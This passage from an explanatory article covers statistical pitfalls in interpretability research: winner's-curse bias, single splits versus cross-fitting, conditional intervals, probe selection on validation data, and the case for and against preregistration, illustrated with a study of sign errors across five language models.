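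Some researchers use software to limit themselves to one look at the held-out data. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studies neural networks that model fluids, a frozen script opened each held-out set once. For the later experiments, the code opened a set only if the preregistration was in version control and unmodified. Agarwal and colleagues had a written rule that they could restart a run after a technical crash but not after a result they disliked.

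### Single splits, cross-fitting and conditional intervals

With a single split, the researcher uses some of the data only to choose and the rest only to measure. In cross-fitting, the researcher chooses on the first half and measures on the second, then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two measurements.

The table compares these methods for two dictionaries with 200 scored features each. Both true rates are set to 50% in the first two columns and 10 percentage points apart in the last. All figures are calculated from these assumptions, and "typical error" means root-mean-square error.

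| Method | Average error, points | Typical error, points | Chance of choosing the worse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, all 200 features | +2.0 | 3.5 | 2% |
| Single split, 100 and 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 4.1 | 8% in each half |

Both corrections remove the bias but have a larger typical error than the uncorrected rate, because they measure the winner with less data. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision, but its two halves can produce different winners. When the true rates are equal, this happens half the time, and the average then describes neither dictionary. The usual error bar is also too narrow, because the two measurements are correlated. In this example, a 95% interval would contain the true rate about 92% of the time.

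*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Cross-fitting was best for removing bias when the treatments were equal or moderately different, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more. Using all the data was best for picking the better treatment, whatever the difference.

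These cutoffs don't apply directly to interpretability scores. With 100 participants, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations is four standard errors and a gap of 0.2 is one. With 2,000 features per dictionary, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is more than six standard errors, so the gap in standard errors is the better guide. In the table's example, a true gap of 10 points is about two standard errors, and the winner's uncorrected rate is only about 0.3 points too high. Because selection also inflates the observed lead, a cautious team would want a lead of at least three standard errors before skipping the correction.

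Conditional intervals use all the data for both purposes and correct for the selection mathematically. If a dictionary won, its score S must have been above the runner-up's score L. For a true rate μ and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the chance that a winner scores no more than s is

$$P(S \le s \mid S > L) = \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} .$$

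The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Suppose the winner scores 58%, the runner-up scores 48%, and the noise is 3.5 points. The interval runs from 51% to 65%, almost the same as without a correction. If the runner-up scores 57% instead, the interval runs from about 13% to 64%. A winner that is barely ahead could have won almost entirely by luck, so its score puts only a weak lower limit on its true rate.

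*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shortens these intervals by making the selection slightly random. The highest-scoring options are the most likely to be chosen but aren't certain to be. In simulations that selected three winners from normally distributed scores, older conditional intervals were about five and a half times as long as the new ones when the winners were barely ahead, and twice as long when they were clearly ahead. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length to the new ones but chose noticeably worse winners. However, a team has to use the random rule from the start and can't apply it to features it has already picked by score.

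*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews several ways to get valid intervals when the data determine the question. A conditional interval requires an explicit selection rule, so it can't be computed if a researcher picked a feature because its examples looked striking. Scoring the feature on new passages still works in that case. New text is usually easy to get, so most interpretability teams can choose features with all their existing data and then collect more for the final score. Cross-fitting and conditional intervals are more useful where data are scarce, as with rare features, human ratings or a few expensive dictionaries.

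### Splitting does not repair a bad model

Splitting the data works when the second half measures the result directly. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined cases where a model's predictions replace that measurement, such as predicted employment if refugees had gone to other cities. In a synthetic version of the refugee problem where no assignment could beat a random one, standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60%.

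Bastani and colleagues also proved that such false gains can survive when researchers train one model to make the decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. Both models can err in the same direction, either because their form is too simple or because regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme estimates) distorts predictions where data are sparse. The second model then overestimates the benefit of the decisions because it shares the error that led to them. The result doesn't show that published gains from refugee matching are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the teams they had criticised developed estimates that don't depend on such an evaluation model.

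Suppose a team trains a small model to predict interpretability scores, and its predictions are 0.10 too high for features that respond to a single word. Picking the features with the highest predictions will favour those features, and a second model trained on other features will probably overrate them too. The team therefore has to run the actual scorer on the features it picked. Scoring chosen features on fresh passages avoids this problem because the result is a plain average.

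### Probes chosen on validation data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help people train probes. They collected 113 binary classification tasks. To simulate a practitioner's choice among five ordinary methods, they picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data for each task and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options.

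In standard conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Apart from noise in the test data, an extra option can lower performance only if it scores best on the validation data when another method is actually better. If the researchers had picked the best of many SAE probes by test score, they could have mistaken a lucky score for an advantage. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with little training data or unbalanced classes, though the practitioner picked them for up to 40 tasks.

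The test data influenced some earlier choices. Kantamneni and colleagues narrowed down the SAEs using their average test AUC across all tasks. This favors the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they failed to improve the results. They also used the layer where the ordinary methods did best, which could have worked against the SAE probes.

Validation data are also a good guide only if they resemble the test data. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples, the validation labels were corrupted too. They therefore compared ordinary logistic regression with one fixed SAE probe instead of using those labels to choose a probe.

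### Hypotheses about text

Social scientists use SAEs to find patterns in text that might explain an outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) lists three earlier papers that did this and recommends combining the search with tests designed for many hypotheses.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), for example, compares each feature's average activation between two labelled groups of texts and keeps between 16 and 256 features with the largest differences. It then fits a classifier to those features and ranks them by the size of their weights. Cross-validation sets the strength of the classifier's penalty, but only after the labels have been used to choose the features. The weights can therefore rank candidate features but can't also test them.

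A held-out test uses texts that played no part in the search. Suppose a researcher searches half of a set of restaurant reviews and finds a feature that is more active in reviews with low ratings, with the explanation "Complaints about waiting". A language model then reads the other half without seeing the ratings and marks each review that complains about waiting. The researcher tests whether the marked reviews have lower ratings than the rest, correcting for multiple comparisons if there are 20 such hypotheses.

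This tests whether the sentence is true of reviews, not whether it explains the feature. The second half does not use the SAE, so a poor explanation of a feature could still pass. A high success rate would show that SAEs are a good source of hypotheses, but it would not be an interpretability rate.

### Six predictions about sign errors

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know which layers of a language model write a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics, and whether changing the activations there would fix the sign. They used 1,000 cases from five models to choose layers and a direction in the activations, and kept 2,253 others for testing. For each model, they wrote six predictions with numerical pass marks and committed them to version control before computing any held-out result.

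One prediction for Llama was that the wrong sign would have its largest lead in the last quarter of the layers for at least 60% of errors in computing determinants. This happened for 79% of them. Across the five models, 23 of 29 predictions passed.

| Model | Passed | Fell short | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 0 | The researchers added one test later and labelled it exploratory |
| Phi | 6 | 0 | Three predictions said that interventions would have little effect |
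| Mistral | 5 | 1 | 55.7% of integration errors arose late; the pass mark was 60% |
| Qwen | 5 | 1 | At the chosen layers, plus and minus separated in the opposite order |
| Gemma | 1 | 4 | The researchers withdrew the sixth pass mark before measuring |

The total is slightly generous. Without Llama's exploratory test, it is 22 of 28. Phi missed the pass mark for integration errors (92.2% against 95%), but its prediction passed because its plan had a rule that combined the two tasks. A similar shortfall counted as a failure for Mistral. Counting Phi's as a failure too gives 21 of 28, or 75%. The pass marks also differ in difficulty, so the total is not a success rate for a single standard test.

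The predictions for Phi are the most informative. The researchers predicted that the intervention would flip at most 10% of Phi's wrong signs, and it flipped 4%. The same intervention flipped 57.5% of Mistral's errors on the same task, which is evidence that the prediction for Phi didn't pass just because the test was too weak to detect an effect.

A frozen plan can commit researchers to a weaker choice of layers. For Gemma, the plan specified layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data later indicated 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues scored the planned layers and recorded four near misses. But their main text reports stronger effects at the layers chosen using the held-out data, so those effects still need to be tested on new cases.

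Testing on held-out data made each measurement fair, but selection still affected which held-out result came first in the abstract. In that result, the intervention flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs for Llama on integration problems. This is the highest rate among ten combinations of model and task, and it comes from a very small group. The same intervention flipped 8 of 12 on the discovery cases.

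### The case for preregistration

Preregistration makes failures harder to leave out. Without a preregistered plan, Agarwal and colleagues could have reported only Gemma's better layers. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), the researchers fixed their hypotheses and decision rule before testing a geometric property of SAE features in Gemma, then reported the opposite of the result they had set out to support. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, lists 14 predictions fixed in advance, with the researchers' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

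Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on language models need preregistration because researchers have many defensible choices and each run is cheap. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only one combination. Setting up explainers and scorers involves the same kinds of choices.

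Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration would have this effect if it reduces selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also study different questions.

### The case against, and some answers

Much interpretability work is exploratory, and nobody can write a useful prediction about a feature before looking at it. A plan made too early can test the wrong thing, as Gemma's did. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration could add stress and lengthen projects, although they recommended it overall. They also note that AI conferences and journals did not require it.

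These are reasons to preregister only the final test. A team can explore 50 features freely, write down what it thinks five of them do, and then test those five on new passages.

A more serious objection is that a team can run the experiment privately before registering it. Agarwal and colleagues put the held-out cases in the same commit as each plan, which shows that they didn't swap cases afterwards. But even if the plan is completely honest, an outsider can't tell whether anyone had already run the tests.

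A private timestamp has the same weakness. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for a language model, froze its plan at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026 and recorded the file's hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. The repository was not public, and its owner can set the date on a commit. A hash published with the results therefore proves only that the file has not changed since the hash appeared. The researchers disclose that they already knew the results of two earlier studies when they wrote the plan.

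Public registers make a plan's date verifiable, because an independent organisation records when the plan arrived. Vaccaro notes that one of them, OSF Registries, holds more than 100,000 public registrations. A register can't show what a team did before it registered its plan, so her template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the team tried in development.

A preregistered test gives stronger protection when it depends on data that did not exist at registration. The team could test on articles published after that date, or select its test features using a random seed from a later lottery draw. Trying out the test privately before registering it would then do little harm. But a team could still register five such tests and publish only the best, so the register has to list all five plans and their outcomes.

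Reporting every run helps counter selective publication. The public ledger for *Natural Ungrokking* lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and the researchers never reclassify an unscorable prediction as passed or failed. A similar ledger for an interpretability rate would list every dictionary, prompt and threshold the team tried, with its result.

The easiest remedy is to label findings that were not preregistered. Chen did this when reporting the overlap between the passages delphi uses for explaining and those it uses for scoring, so readers know to treat the overlap as a reason for a new test.
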